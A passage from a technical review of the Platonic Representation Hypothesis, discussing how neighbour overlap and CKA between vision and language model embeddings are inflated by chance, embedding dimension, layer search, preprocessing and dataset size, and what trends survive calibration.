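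Overlap with the reference rose over the ten passes in most environments for predictors built on two other transformers, SigLIP and MAE, but stayed low for one built on a ResNet. The overlap did not come only from similarity between the vision models, because after one pass it was mostly lower than it had been between the vision models themselves, and it often recovered with further training. Learning to predict the same environment seems to make these networks' representations more similar, at least when their vision models are of the same general type.

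This rise had little to do with how well the models performed. In one maze task, the ResNet-based model had the lowest overlap with the reference but succeeded in 76% of trials, while the models built on the three larger versions of DINOv2 had the highest overlap and succeeded in 72% to 74%. Overlap also did not rise steadily with training beyond ten passes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models converge when they are trained on the same task than that they converge as they become more capable.

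Researchers can also compare models with the brain, which was not trained on internet data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Several of the studies found that larger language models match brain activity better, and one found that each doubling of model size improves the match by about the same amount.

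In 22 of the 25 studies, researchers trained a linear map from a model's embeddings to brain activity and scored how well it predicted the recordings, rather than measuring neighbour overlap. Longer embeddings give this map more numbers to work with, and larger models usually have longer embeddings. When Lin and colleagues controlled for embedding length by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. In another of the studies, by Hosseini and colleagues, models trained on 100 million words came close to the best match with brain activity and did as well as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues still judge that the studies support the hypothesis overall, but the support for an effect of model size is weaker than the number of positive studies suggests.

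### What a correlation across model families cannot separate

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Training on more data and tasks rules out more of the possible representations, larger networks can come closer to the best one, and larger networks are more strongly biased toward simple solutions. A plot of overlap against benchmark scores can't separate the effects of data and tasks from those of size, because strong and weak models usually differ in both.

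A large Llama 3 model and a small BLOOM model differ in more than capability. They have different architectures and were trained on different texts, in different amounts and at different times. Newer collections of web text may contain more image captions, perhaps including the Wikipedia captions used in the test. Any of these differences could raise overlap while benchmark scores rise for some other reason.

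Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, show how much the training method and data can matter. A *JEPA* (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to give similar embeddings to two views of the same thing. Their best version for text uses two captions of the same scene as the views. A 109-million-parameter model trained this way reached an overlap of 0.184 with DINOv2 on the original WIT pairs, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model about 660 times larger.

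Overlap also depended on the training method and the data. On one collection of texts attached to web images, the JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to reach an overlap of 0.109, while a model trained to predict the next token needed 900 million to reach 0.111. A JEPA with 33 million parameters scored 0.034 after training on a small set of photograph captions and 0.125 after training on the texts of 50 million web images. The second score is about the same as those of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

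These small models have an advantage because they learn from texts about pictures, and the best of them learn which texts describe the same scene. But they are not more capable overall than Qwen2.5-72B. If a small specialised encoder can score higher than a large general model, a high score is not evidence of general capability, and a rise in scores across model families could come from changes in their training data.

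Comparisons within one family hold more of these factors constant. The Qwen2.5 scores suggest that size still has some effect, since overlap rose from about 0.125 to 0.154 with a 24-fold increase in parameters, from 3 to 72 billion. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) isolates the effect of size in vision models more cleanly by comparing DINO models with 300 million and 2 billion parameters that learned from the same 2 billion images. A third model has 7 billion parameters but learned from 8 billion images, which mixes the effects of size and data. The same design for language models would need several sizes trained on identical text, with each one's overlap measured against the same vision model.

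## Correcting for chance, embedding dimension and the search over layers

Larger models in a family are usually more capable, but they also usually have longer embeddings and more layers, which can raise a similarity score even between models that have nothing in common. A rise in scores with model size is therefore ambiguous until we know how much of it size alone would produce. Size alone produces almost none of the rise in neighbour overlap, but it can produce most of a CKA score.

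### What unrelated models score on neighbour overlap

Suppose we shuffle the captions. The vision model's list of neighbours for photograph 17 stays as it was. The language model's list for item 17 becomes a random draw of *k* items from the other *n* − 1, because the shuffle has scattered the pair numbers. Each of the *k* items on the vision model's list has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of also being in that draw, so the two lists share *k* × *k*/(*n* − 1) items on average. Dividing by *k*, as the overlap score does, gives

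chance level = k / (n − 1)

With ten neighbours among 1,024 items, the overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. Two unrelated models would therefore share roughly one neighbour for every ten items.

The formula for chance overlap doesn't include the embedding dimension. Distances determine which items are on each neighbour list, but after a random shuffle the expected overlap depends only on the length of the lists and the number of candidates. A model with 200 coordinates therefore has the same chance level as one with 8,000. Gröger and colleagues prove this for independent random embeddings, and Shi and colleagues show that it holds for any two fixed models as long as the shuffle is random. In reviewing earlier work, Gröger and colleagues also write that the crowding of distances in high dimensions inflates random neighbour overlap, but their own proof shows that it doesn't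 raise the average.

Chance scores also vary little around this average. If we treat the items as independent, the variance that Gröger and colleagues derive for a single item implies a standard deviation of about 0.001 for the whole score with 1,024 items. The original study's best score of 0.16 is about 16 times the chance level and far outside the range that random pairing would produce.

High dimension can still affect the overlap by producing *hubs*, items that are near neighbours of very many others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one photograph is on every other photograph's list and its caption is on every other caption's list. Every other item then shares at least that neighbour, which adds about 0.1 to the overlap. Shuffling would hardly reveal the problem, because it pairs the two hubs again only once in 1,024 attempts. The models do agree in a narrow sense, since both place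 the same pair close to everything, but this is weak evidence about how they arrange the rest. Counting how often each item appears on the lists would reveal such hubs.

### Why the chance level of CKA depends on dimension

CKA behaves differently because of the diagonal of each similarity table, which holds each item's similarity to itself. Shuffling the captions moves rows and columns together, so these entries stay on the diagonal, and they are positive in both tables. CKA adds up the products of matching entries, so the diagonals contribute a positive amount even when the other products nearly cancel.

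The size of that contribution depends on how the points are spread. If they vary along only a few directions, many pairs of items have strongly positive or negative similarities, and the diagonal contributes little. If they vary about equally along many directions, most items are nearly at right angles once we subtract the averages, so the diagonal dominates and any two such tables look alike.

Averaged over all shuffles, as Shi and colleagues show, CKA is exactly

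chance level of CKA = √(r_A × r_B) / (n − 1)

where r_A and r_B are the *effective dimensions* of the two representations. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation along each independent direction, the effective dimension is

r = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four directions with variation 1 each give 16/4 = 4. If one of them has variation 10 instead, the result is 169/103, or about 1.6, because that direction accounts for most of the total variation.

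With 1,024 items, the chance level of CKA is about 0.01 when both representations have an effective dimension of 10, which is similar to the chance level of neighbour overlap. It is about 0.1 when both have an effective dimension of 100, and about 0.03 when one has 10 and the other 100. Pure noise with as many coordinates as items has an effective dimension of about half the number of items, so two unrelated sets of noise would have a CKA of about 0.5.

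Gröger and colleagues confirmed the pattern on independent random data with up to 2,048 coordinates. As the number of coordinates grew relative to the number of items, CKA between the unrelated sets approached 0.8, while neighbour overlap stayed below 0.1. They also proved that CKA can be inflated when two representations have some true similarity. For the kind of embeddings they analysed, measured CKA approaches 1 as the number of coordinates grows and the number of items stays fixed, however weak that similarity is.

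The effect also appears in real networks. Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of vision models of different widths from the same family on 1,024 Wikipedia images. The amount they had to subtract for chance rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) object that reasoning based on random numbers may not apply to trained networks, which are highly structured. They propose instead that wider models agree more because the directions they use to represent attributes interfere less with each other. In their account, a network represents an object by adding up directions that stand for its attributes, such as "furry" or "outdoors", and a wider network has room to keep these directions closer to perpendicular. In 30 models, they found that the attribute directions got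 closer to perpendicular as width increased, but the embeddings themselves did not.

That may well be partly true, but a correction is still needed. The formula for CKA's chance level doesn't depend on the networks being random. It holds for any two similarity tables, however structured, because only the shuffle is random. Wider models could agree more for the reason Bangachev and colleagues give and also have a higher chance level, in which case the raw score combines both effects.

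### The highest of many layer scores

Taking the maximum score over all layer pairs is a second source of inflation. Even if every pair scores at chance on average, the highest score will tend to be above chance, and more so for deeper models because they have more pairs to compare. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while models with 24 and 32 layers have 768.

Gröger and colleagues derive an upper limit on this effect. If chance scores have mean μ and typical spread σ, the expected maximum over *M* layer pairs is at most

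μ + C × σ × √(log M)

where C is a constant. The limit holds even though neighbouring layers resemble each other, which in practice reduces the effective number of chances. The square root of a logarithm grows slowly, so doubling the depth of both models raises the maximum only a little. The spread σ matters more.

For neighbour overlap, σ is about 0.001. If all the layer pairs were independent, the expected maximum would be about 0.012 with 144 pairs and 0.013 with 768. Deeper models therefore get an unfair advantage, but it is hundreds of times smaller than the scores in question. For CKA, the chance level varies from layer to layer even before the search, and the layers with the largest effective dimensions can raise the maximum much further.

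To isolate the effect of depth, Gröger and colleagues built pairs of artificial models whose layers were independent noise and computed the highest CKA between any layer of one and any layer of the other. Models with 128 layers scored systematically higher than models with two. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still left some inflation, because this again selected the pair that scored highest by chance.

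### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues therefore correct the number a study finally reports, accounting for the search that produced it. When that number is a maximum over layers, the procedure has five steps.

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers with the true pairing of photographs and captions, and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle at every layer of the language model. Recompute every layer pair and keep the highest score again.
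3. Repeat the shuffle at least 200 times.
4. Sort the true score together with the shuffled ones and find the value 95% of the way up. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores. It serves as the threshold.
5. Rescale the true score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1. Scores below the threshold also become 0.

Written out, the last step is

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

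Suppose the highest overlap is 0.135 and the threshold is 0.012. The calibrated score is then 0.123/0.988, or about 0.124. A CKA of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 would have almost the same calibrated score, 0.125, which is less than half its original value.

Using one shuffle for all layers matters because adjacent layers in a real model resemble each other. If each layer had its own shuffle, the shuffled scores would be more independent than the real ones, and their maximum would be too high. A single shuffle breaks the link between pictures and text but keeps each model's internal structure.

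The same shuffles give a p-value, based on the share of shuffled scores at least as high as the true one. If the two models are unrelated, the procedure gives a calibrated score above 0 at most 5% of the time. Shuffling takes little compute for neighbour overlap, because a program can find the neighbours once and then relabel them for each shuffle. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles took 52 milliseconds per layer pair.

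### What remained of the trends

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to the original experiment, with 12 language models, 17 vision models and the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. For each measure, they computed the correlation between the language models' ranking by ability and the similarity score across all 204 combinations, before and after calibration. Procrustes similarity, which rotates one set of points onto the other and measures how far apart they remain, took more computation to calibrate, so they computed it for only 48 combinations.

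| Measure | Correlation with ability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA without the diagonal (unbiased) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The measures that use every pair of items lose much of their trend, while those that use only near neighbours keep it. The conclusions hold at thresholds of 90%, 95% and 99%, and whether ability enters as a rank or as the models' actual success at predicting text.

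Gröger and colleagues describe the trend in CKA as disappearing, but "weakening" would be fairer for linear CKA, where the correlation is still 0.45. All 204 combinations also scored significantly above chance on both the all-pairs and the local measures. Vision and language models do agree to some extent on the overall arrangement of items, but after calibration there is much less sign that better language models agree more.

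This contrast is the basis of the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, the narrower claim that networks converge only on which inputs are near each other. The name refers to Aristotle's treatment of relations in his *Categories*. Because the Platonic hypothesis implies this weaker claim, Gröger and colleagues present it as refining that hypothesis rather than refuting it.

#### Whether models agree on local distances

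Gröger and colleagues leave distances out of their hypothesis because of their tests with the version of CKA that gives weight only to close pairs. It replaces each similarity with

exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

Here σ is a bandwidth that sets how quickly a pair's weight falls with distance. Gröger and colleagues tried four bandwidths. At 0.1, the narrowest, raw scores were close to 1, but calibrated scores were about 0 and most combinations were indistinguishable from chance. At 0.5, agreement exceeded chance and rose with model size before levelling off. At 2 and 5, agreement also exceeded chance but stayed flat as model size grew.

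The result at a bandwidth of 0.1 is weaker evidence than it seems. For embeddings of length one, two items with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are about 0.45 apart, and this bandwidth gives them a weight of about 0.00005. Almost every off-diagonal entry is then close to zero in both models, which explains why the raw scores are near 1. Such entries can hardly show agreement on distances, even if there is some. With a bandwidth of 0.5, the same pair has a weight of 0.67, and the models agree more than expected by chance. Together, the four results suggest that agreement on distances is modest rather than absent, and that it stops growing.

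Results were more consistent when the number of neighbours was varied. Overlap stayed well above chance at every setting from 10 to 100, but the rise with model size was clearest at 10, and at 100 it flattened for the larger models. As models grow, they therefore seem to agree more on the closest neighbours in particular, although ten of 1,024 items is still a fairly broad definition of "close".

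#### Video

The results for video showed a similar contrast. Gröger and colleagues compared the same three families of language models with VideoMAE, a family of video models trained to fill in hidden parts of a clip, on 1,024 video-text pairs. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with model size. Neighbour overlap rose clearly with the language models' ability for the two largest video models, but not for the two smaller ones.

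Gröger and colleagues interpret the small video models as a bottleneck, since a weak model limits agreement however good the other model is. Further training on labelled human actions also raised the video models' overlap with language models. This fits the idea that more capable models agree more, but because action labels are words, learning them could bring a video model closer to language without making it better in general.

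#### A possible reason why only neighbours agree

Gröger and colleagues leave open why models should agree on neighbours without agreeing on the overall arrangement. Bangachev and colleagues offer a model in which this would happen. Each object has a small set of attributes that is the same for every network, but each network gives the attributes its own weights. The similarity of two objects is then roughly

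Σ (weight in the first object × weight in the second), summed over the attributes they share

plus an error from attribute directions that are not quite at right angles and another from imperfect learning. A wolf and a dog share many attributes, so they come out close in any network whose errors are small. A dog and a truck share few and come out far apart. The exact similarities still differ between networks because the weights differ.

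Bangachev and colleagues prove a version of this with explicit limits. If two objects share enough attributes, their similarity must exceed a certain level, and any two objects whose similarity exceeds that level must share a minimum number of attributes. The proof requires both errors to be small and every attribute's weight to fall within a fixed range. It also assumes that all networks use the same attributes, which is close to what the convergence hypothesis is meant to establish. Their result therefore shows that the Aristotelian pattern is coherent, but it isn't evidence that models converge.

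### When the pairs come in groups

The calibration assumes *exchangeability*, which means that if the models were unrelated, any pairing of photographs and captions would be as likely as any other. Gröger and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail when items come in groups, such as several pictures of the same subject. The remedy is a shuffle that preserves the groups, for instance by exchanging captions only within each group.

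An invented example shows how much the choice of shuffle can matter. Suppose the 1,024 pairs fall into 16 topics of 64 each, and two models agree on the topic of every item but on nothing else. In each model, an item's ten nearest neighbours are then random members of its topic, so the expected overlap is 10/63, or about 0.16, which happens to equal the original study's best score.

If we shuffle all the captions freely, the threshold stays near 0.01 and the calibrated score is about 0.15. This correctly shows that the models are related, but agreement on the 16 topics alone would produce the whole score. If we shuffle only within topics, chance rises to 0.16 and the calibrated score falls to about 0. A calibrated score from a free shuffle therefore doesn't distinguish agreement on broad topics from agreement on detail. Real scores need not come from topic agreement alone, and the Wikipedia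 pairs don't divide neatly into 16 topics.

### Calibration that reverses a trend

Shi and colleagues accept the correction for a single pair of layers but question its use on the maximum score across layer pairs. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level at every layer pair, so the threshold for the maximum is nearly the same for all models. CKA's chance level varies with the effective dimension of each layer. The threshold for its maximum is set by the layers with the highest chance levels, but the highest observed score may come from other layers, where the chance level is much lower.

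Suppose a small model has a highest CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger one has a highest CKA of 0.36 and a threshold of 0.20. Their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so the larger model appears to agree less after calibration. If its 0.36 came from a layer pair with a chance level of 0.10, most of the extra subtraction did not reflect chance similarity between those two layers.

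To test this, Shi and colleagues measured CKA trends in four families of language models, using the layer maximum. They defined the trend as the rank correlation between model size and score, averaged over the vision models. It is 1 if the score always rises with size and −1 if it always falls.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | CKA trend before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
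| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold closely followed the highest chance level of any layer pair. Shi and colleagues could compute that chance level from each model on its own. The trend remained in Pythia, where raw CKA rose by 0.024 with each doubling of size and the threshold by only 0.0063. It vanished, shrank or reversed in the other three families, where the chance level grew at least as fast as the score. Trends in neighbour overlap changed by 0.06 or less in every family.

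When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, calibration never changed the direction of the CKA trend. They conclude that the trend can disappear because of how Gröger and colleagues combined calibration with the search over layers, and that whether the overall arrangement converges is still an open question.

Their explanation doesn't account for everything. In LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum should have avoided the mismatch, and they had predicted that the trend would keep its direction, but it reversed to −0.88. They had also registered a prediction that calibration would substantially lower the trend in Pythia, but it did not.

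LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three sizes each. Three sizes can come in six orders, so even a perfect rise has a one-in-six probability of occurring by chance. Averaging over many vision models doesn't help much, because they are all compared with the same three language models. Size, depth and width also increase together within these families. The reversal in LLaMA-1 is good evidence that the protocol can change the sign of a trend, but poor evidence about whether agreement with vision models generally rises or falls as language models get larger.

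The two groups also disagree about CKA without the diagonal. Leaving out the diagonal brings the chance level to 0 for every layer pair, and Shi and colleagues show that with 1,024 items the shuffled scores typically stay within about 0.001 of 0. Calibration therefore subtracts a small and nearly constant amount, which should leave a correlation almost unchanged. Shi and colleagues found changes of 0.06 or less, but Gröger and colleagues report a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. Gröger and colleagues used a different set of language models and may have used a different form of similarity, but neither difference obviously explains the gap. Until someone explains it, this row of their results is weak evidence that overall convergence was an illusion.

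RSA also avoids the problem. It uses all the distances, but Gröger and colleagues found in tests on noise that its chance level stays near zero whatever the width. They don't report how RSA scores change with ability for real vision and language models, but in Koepke and colleagues' tests the scores rose among the older language models before levelling off. That supports Shi and colleagues' view that the question is open, because RSA, an all-pairs measure without the width problem, did show a trend over much the same models.

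### How preprocessing can reverse the trend in overlap

Neighbour overlap passes the checks on width and depth, but its trend can still change with how the embeddings are clamped and normalised. Shi and colleagues compared the original method, which does both, with normalising alone. They used the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models and subtracted the average score obtained after shuffling.

| Preprocessing | Trend in neighbour overlap | Trend in CKA |
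|---|---|---|
| Clamp and normalise | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Normalise only | −0.92 | −1.00 |

Both rows use the same models, photographs and captions. Larger BLOOMZ models agree more with vision models than smaller ones do when clamping is used, but less when it is not. A likely reason is that clamping reduces a few extremely large coordinates. If these coordinates carry little information about the caption and become more dominant in larger models, then without clamping they would increasingly determine which captions count as near.

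On that reading, clamping reveals existing agreement, and the positive trend is the more meaningful one. But the choice to clamp needs to be justified independently of the result, because other ways of handling extreme values might give other trends. The reversal also concerns one family at one depth. Herbst and colleagues describe only normalisation in their method and still found a positive relation with ability on detailed captions, using the best layers of 21 models.

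Another option is centring, which subtracts a model's average embedding from every item. Bangachev and colleagues do this and then normalise, and report that it consistently raises the agreement between models. Subtracting the average doesn't change the distance between any two items, but normalising afterwards does, because centring has changed the embeddings' lengths. If all the captions in a set share a large common component, the angles between their original embeddings are small, and removing that component lets the differences between captions determine which are neighbours. Two studies that handle the average differently can therefore report different overlaps for the same models without either being wrong.

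### Where in the networks the agreement sits

The maximum over layers doesn't show which layers produced it. Herbst and colleagues published the agreement between each layer of the vision model DINOv3 and each layer of the language model Qwen3-8B on the Wikipedia pairs. Agreement appears mainly in the later layers of both models and peaks at 0.143, between layer 21 of the vision model and layer 30 of the language model. Early layers have little in common because they mostly represent edges and textures in the vision model and individual words in the language model.

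Herbst and colleagues found that the last layers were never the best match in any combination they tested, and were sometimes far from it. A study that uses only final layers will therefore underestimate how much two models agree. A language model's last layer prepares the prediction of the next token, which may make its embeddings describe the whole caption less well. Agreement at the final layers was also generally a poorer guide to a language model's benchmark scores.

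Among models of the same kind, the pattern of agreement across layers depends on which models are compared. Two vision models agree in three broad blocks, roughly early layers with early, middle with middle and late with late. A language model that generates text and one trained to produce embeddings agree best in their early and middle layers, whereas two generative models often agree best in later ones. No single rule for choosing layers would suit all these comparisons, which is a reason to keep the search over layers and calibrate it.

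Herbst and colleagues also examined where in the embeddings the agreement lies. For each layer of each model, they used *principal component analysis* (PCA) to find the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and kept only those directions. On the Wikipedia pairs, keeping enough directions to cover 40% of the variation preserved or slightly improved the overlap for most models. About 100 directions were enough, compared with the 1,536 to 5,120 coordinates of the original language embeddings. With very few directions, the overlap fell sharply.

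On DOCCI, whose captions are long and detailed, preserving the overlap required a larger share of the variation in the models' embeddings than on the Wikipedia set. Compressing the language embeddings to 100 directions still preserved most of the overlap. More detailed captions may spread the shared information over more of the variation, though the two sets also differ in their photographs.

Herbst and colleagues conclude that the agreement sits in a fairly small subspace and that the weaker directions mainly carry noise or information specific to one modality. The slight improvement under compression supports this conclusion, but PCA normally subtracts the average first, and centring alone can raise overlap. A simpler explanation for why 100 directions suffice is that each model's own neighbour lists barely change when it keeps only those directions. Its overlap with any other model would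 then barely change either, and the result would not be specific to what pictures and text share. Comparing each model's neighbours before and after compression would distinguish the two explanations.

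## How the number of samples and neighbours sets the scale of comparison

Correcting for chance does not settle how near an item must be to count as a neighbour. Among the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, ten neighbours are the nearest 1%. Among a million, ten are the nearest 0.001%, and keeping the nearest 1% would require 10,000. The share of items counted as neighbours, *k*/*n*, is the *relative neighbourhood size*. If two studies both use ten neighbours, but one has a thousand items and the other a million, their scores measure agreement at very different distances.

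### What counts as near in a small set

Koepke and colleagues list the captions that a language model places closest to "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog" (Schiermonnikoog is a Dutch island). Among the 1,024 Wikipedia captions, the ten nearest include a Welsh beach, a Swiss mountain, a street in Vienna and a brewpub. Among a million captions, they include a beach on Schiermonnikoog, a map of its national park and lighthouses on other islands. The language model is the same in both cases, but the smaller set contains no closer matches.

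Nearest neighbours are also closer together in a larger set. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set from 1,024 samples to a million, the average cosine similarity between a photograph and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 rose from 0.80 to 0.91. For captions in the language model OpenLLaMA, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76. Even with ten neighbours, the similarities in the large set (0.89 and 0.70) were higher than those with one neighbour in the small set.

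Two models can disagree more when the nearest neighbours are closer. If a set contains a photograph of a car and only one other car, both models will probably pick that other car as the nearest neighbour. In a denser set, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption that names the same car model, seen from any angle. Both choices are reasonable, but the overlap is zero. One real example in the paper is a 2004 Volvo S80 photographed from the rear. Among the 1,024 captions, the language model's nearest neighbour is a 1995 Holden. Among a million, it is the same type of Volvo photographed from the front, with a caption that differs in one word. The vision model chose a different photograph.

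Some made-up numbers show how far this can lower the score. Suppose a set of 1,100 items contains 11 cars, and both models place the cars close together and far from everything else. With *k* = 10, each car's neighbours are the other ten cars in both models, so the overlap for cars is 1. Now make the set 100 times larger. It contains 1,100 cars, made up of ten types in ten poses, with 11 cars for each combination. The vision model puts cars in the same pose first, the language model puts cars of the same type first, and the order is otherwise random. Each model picks ten cars from 109 candidates, and only ten cars are candidates in both. The expected overlap is

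10 × (10/109)² / 10 ≈ 0.008

The two models disagreed about pose and type from the start, but the small set had too few cars to show it. If we count 1,000 neighbours instead of ten, which keeps the neighbourhood the same fraction of the dataset, each list again includes most of the cars and the overlap is about 0.91.

### From a thousand items to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues tested this on real data with DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and looked for their neighbours in larger and larger sets, up to a million Wikipedia pairs or 15 million from LAION, a collection of web images with accompanying text. Because the queries stay the same, the score changes only when new items displace old neighbours. The table gives the scores for the smallest and largest sets, along with the chance level *k*/(*n* − 1).

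| Items searched | k | Share counted as near | Overlap | Chance level | Overlap ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 1% | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.00007% | 0.008 | 0.0000007 | 12,000 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.058 | 0.00098 | 59 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.000007% | 0.001 | 0.00000007 | 15,000 |

As the set of items grew, the overlap fell about 17-fold with ten neighbours and 58-fold with one. When Koepke and colleagues instead set the number of neighbours, *k*, to 1% of the items, the overlap stayed roughly stable.

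The drop doesn't depend on the choice of layers or models. Koepke and colleagues first chose the best pair of layers on the original 1,024 items. They then repeated the experiment on Wikipedia data, choosing the layers again at each dataset size and correcting for chance, and the score still fell. It also fell with larger versions of both models, with two other language models and with two other vision models, and even with CLIP, which was trained with captions. The score for video and sound fell too as the sets grew from about 1,000 to 100,000 items.

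Scores between models of the same modality fell by half at most as the set grew to a million items, while the score between pictures and text fell about fiftyfold. With one neighbour, the overlap between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and the overlap between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. The overlap between DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained by different methods, was lower than for pairs from one family but also fairly stable. The main text of the paper also gives the range of 0.35 to 0.62 for sets of 15 million, but the graphs it cites cover only the million Wikipedia pairs.

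#### How large the remaining overlap is

A score of 0.008 is low but far above chance. Koepke and colleagues put it at about 800 times chance for 15 million items, but that ratio would be right for one million items, where the chance level is 0.00001. At 15 million, their figures give about 12,000 times chance.

To interpret the ratio, suppose that for each query both models narrow the 15 million items to the same pool, then each pick ten from it at random. A pool of 1,250 items, one 12,000th of the set, would give the actual overlap of 10/1,250, or 0.008. If the models agreed only on which 150,000 items, or 1% of the set, were nearest, the overlap would be about 0.00007. The actual score is more than 100 times higher, so some agreement seems to extend to groups much smaller than the nearest 1%. But a few queries may account for most of it.

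The chance level shrinks as the set grows, so the ratio can also rise while the models share fewer neighbours, as it does in the table.

#### Near-duplicates

Some of the remaining agreement comes from duplicates. If a set contains the same picture twice with nearly the same caption, both models will place the copies next to each other, however differently they arrange everything else. Larger collections contain more duplicates, so Koepke and colleagues removed repeated images and captions before drawing their large sets. They reduced each image to a 64-bit fingerprint and treated two images as duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most two bits. Removing repeated images and captions eliminated about 1.2 million of 3.6 million image-caption pairs from Wikipedia and 2.7 million of 20 million from LAION.

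Fingerprints miss some copies, such as a picture cropped a few pixels differently. Koepke and colleagues found very few matches at *k* = 1 in the largest sets, and most were near-duplicates of this kind. With 1,024 queries, an overlap of 0.001 is about one match. One example they print from the 15 million items is a 16th-century miniature of the Battle of Nicopolis, matched with another copy of itself. The score at *k* = 1 is therefore almost no evidence that the models agree on anything beyond recognising the same picture.

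At *k* = 10, the score of 0.008 corresponds to about 80 shared entries among the 10,240 in the queries' neighbour lists. These are harder to dismiss as near-duplicates, because a near-identical picture with a near-identical caption would usually be the closest neighbour in both models and so would also appear at *k* = 1. But a query with several copies could still contribute several entries. Someone would have to inspect the 80 entries to know how much of the apparent fine-scale agreement is real.

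### What happened to the capability trend

Koepke and colleagues reproduced the trend on the 1,024 pairs, where overlap rises as language models become more capable. The trend vanished on a million pairs with *k* = 10. When they raised *k* to 10,000, or 1% of the set, the trend returned and largely matched the one on the small set.

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Koepke and colleagues described the collapse more strongly, with "all models scoring near zero" on a million pairs, and suggested that the original trend may result from the sparse evaluation set. In the revised version, they accept that the trend persists at a relative neighbourhood size of 1% and conclude that it is a trend in coarse agreement. The revised claim is more precise and less damaging, since the original finding still holds at the scale where Huh and colleagues measured it.

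The trend's absence at finer scales is less certain. Part of the evidence is that the gap between language models narrows, but any gap must narrow when all scores fall close to zero. If a weak model's score falls from 0.10 to 0.005 and a strong model's from 0.15 to 0.0075, the strong model still scores 50% higher, but the two would look the same on a graph drawn to the original scale. A rank correlation, or a graph with a logarithmic axis, would show whether stronger models keep a proportional advantage.

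### Whether the surviving agreement is local

Koepke and colleagues object that the neighbourhoods behind Gröger and colleagues' Aristotelian hypothesis are too large to count as local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, and in a collection as varied as Wikipedia, that makes a brewpub a neighbour of a lighthouse. When they examined much smaller neighbourhoods, the agreement between models collapsed.

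Calibration doesn't answer this objection, because it doesn't change which items count as near. Every setting that Gröger and colleagues tried covers at least 1% of the set. The largest, 100 neighbours, covers about 10%, which makes the comparison even coarser.

Their results suggest that the trend is not confined to very broad neighbourhoods, since it was clearer at ten neighbours than at 100. It strengthens as the neighbourhood shrinks from 10% to 1% of the set, then disappears somewhere between 1% and 0.001%. Where it ends within that thousandfold range matters, because if larger models still agreed more on the nearest 0.1%, "local" would be a fair description for many purposes. Shi and colleagues propose measuring the size trend at several values of *k*/*n* to test whether larger models agree more on near neighbours or only on coarse structure. On the million Wikipedia pairs, this would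 mean adding scores for 100 and 1,000 neighbours.

### Neighbours crossing a boundary

Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in overlap to changes at the edge of each neighbour list. In the first model, a boundary separates an item's *k* nearest neighbours from all other items. In the second model, some of those neighbours fall outside the boundary and other items take their places. In the earlier six-item example, c replaced f on item d's list in model B.

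Shi and colleagues prove that any cut-off distance in the second model gives bounds on the number of these replacements. If *X* old neighbours now lie beyond the cut-off and *Y* outsiders now lie within it, the number of replaced neighbours is between *X* and *Y*. For item d, a cut-off of 2 in model B gives *X* = 1 (f, at distance 3) and *Y* = 1 (c, at distance 1), so exactly one neighbour is replaced.

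If the second model's distances from the item vary independently once the first model's are known, some cut-off gives *X* and *Y* the same average, κ. The expected number of replaced neighbours then differs from κ by at most √(κ/2). For ten neighbours and κ = 8, this margin is 2, or 20% of the list. For 1,000 neighbours and κ = 800, it is 20, or 2%. At *k* = 10, the theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why neighbours are lost than for predicting a score.

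As the number of samples grows and *k* stays fixed, an item's *k* nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so small differences between the models affect the overlap more. Suppose that in the vision model the distances from a photograph to the other items are evenly spread, and let density mean the number of items per unit of distance. Each distance in the language model is the same plus a random amount between 0 and 0.02.

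| Density of items | k | Distance to the k-th neighbour in the vision model | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.975 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.975 |

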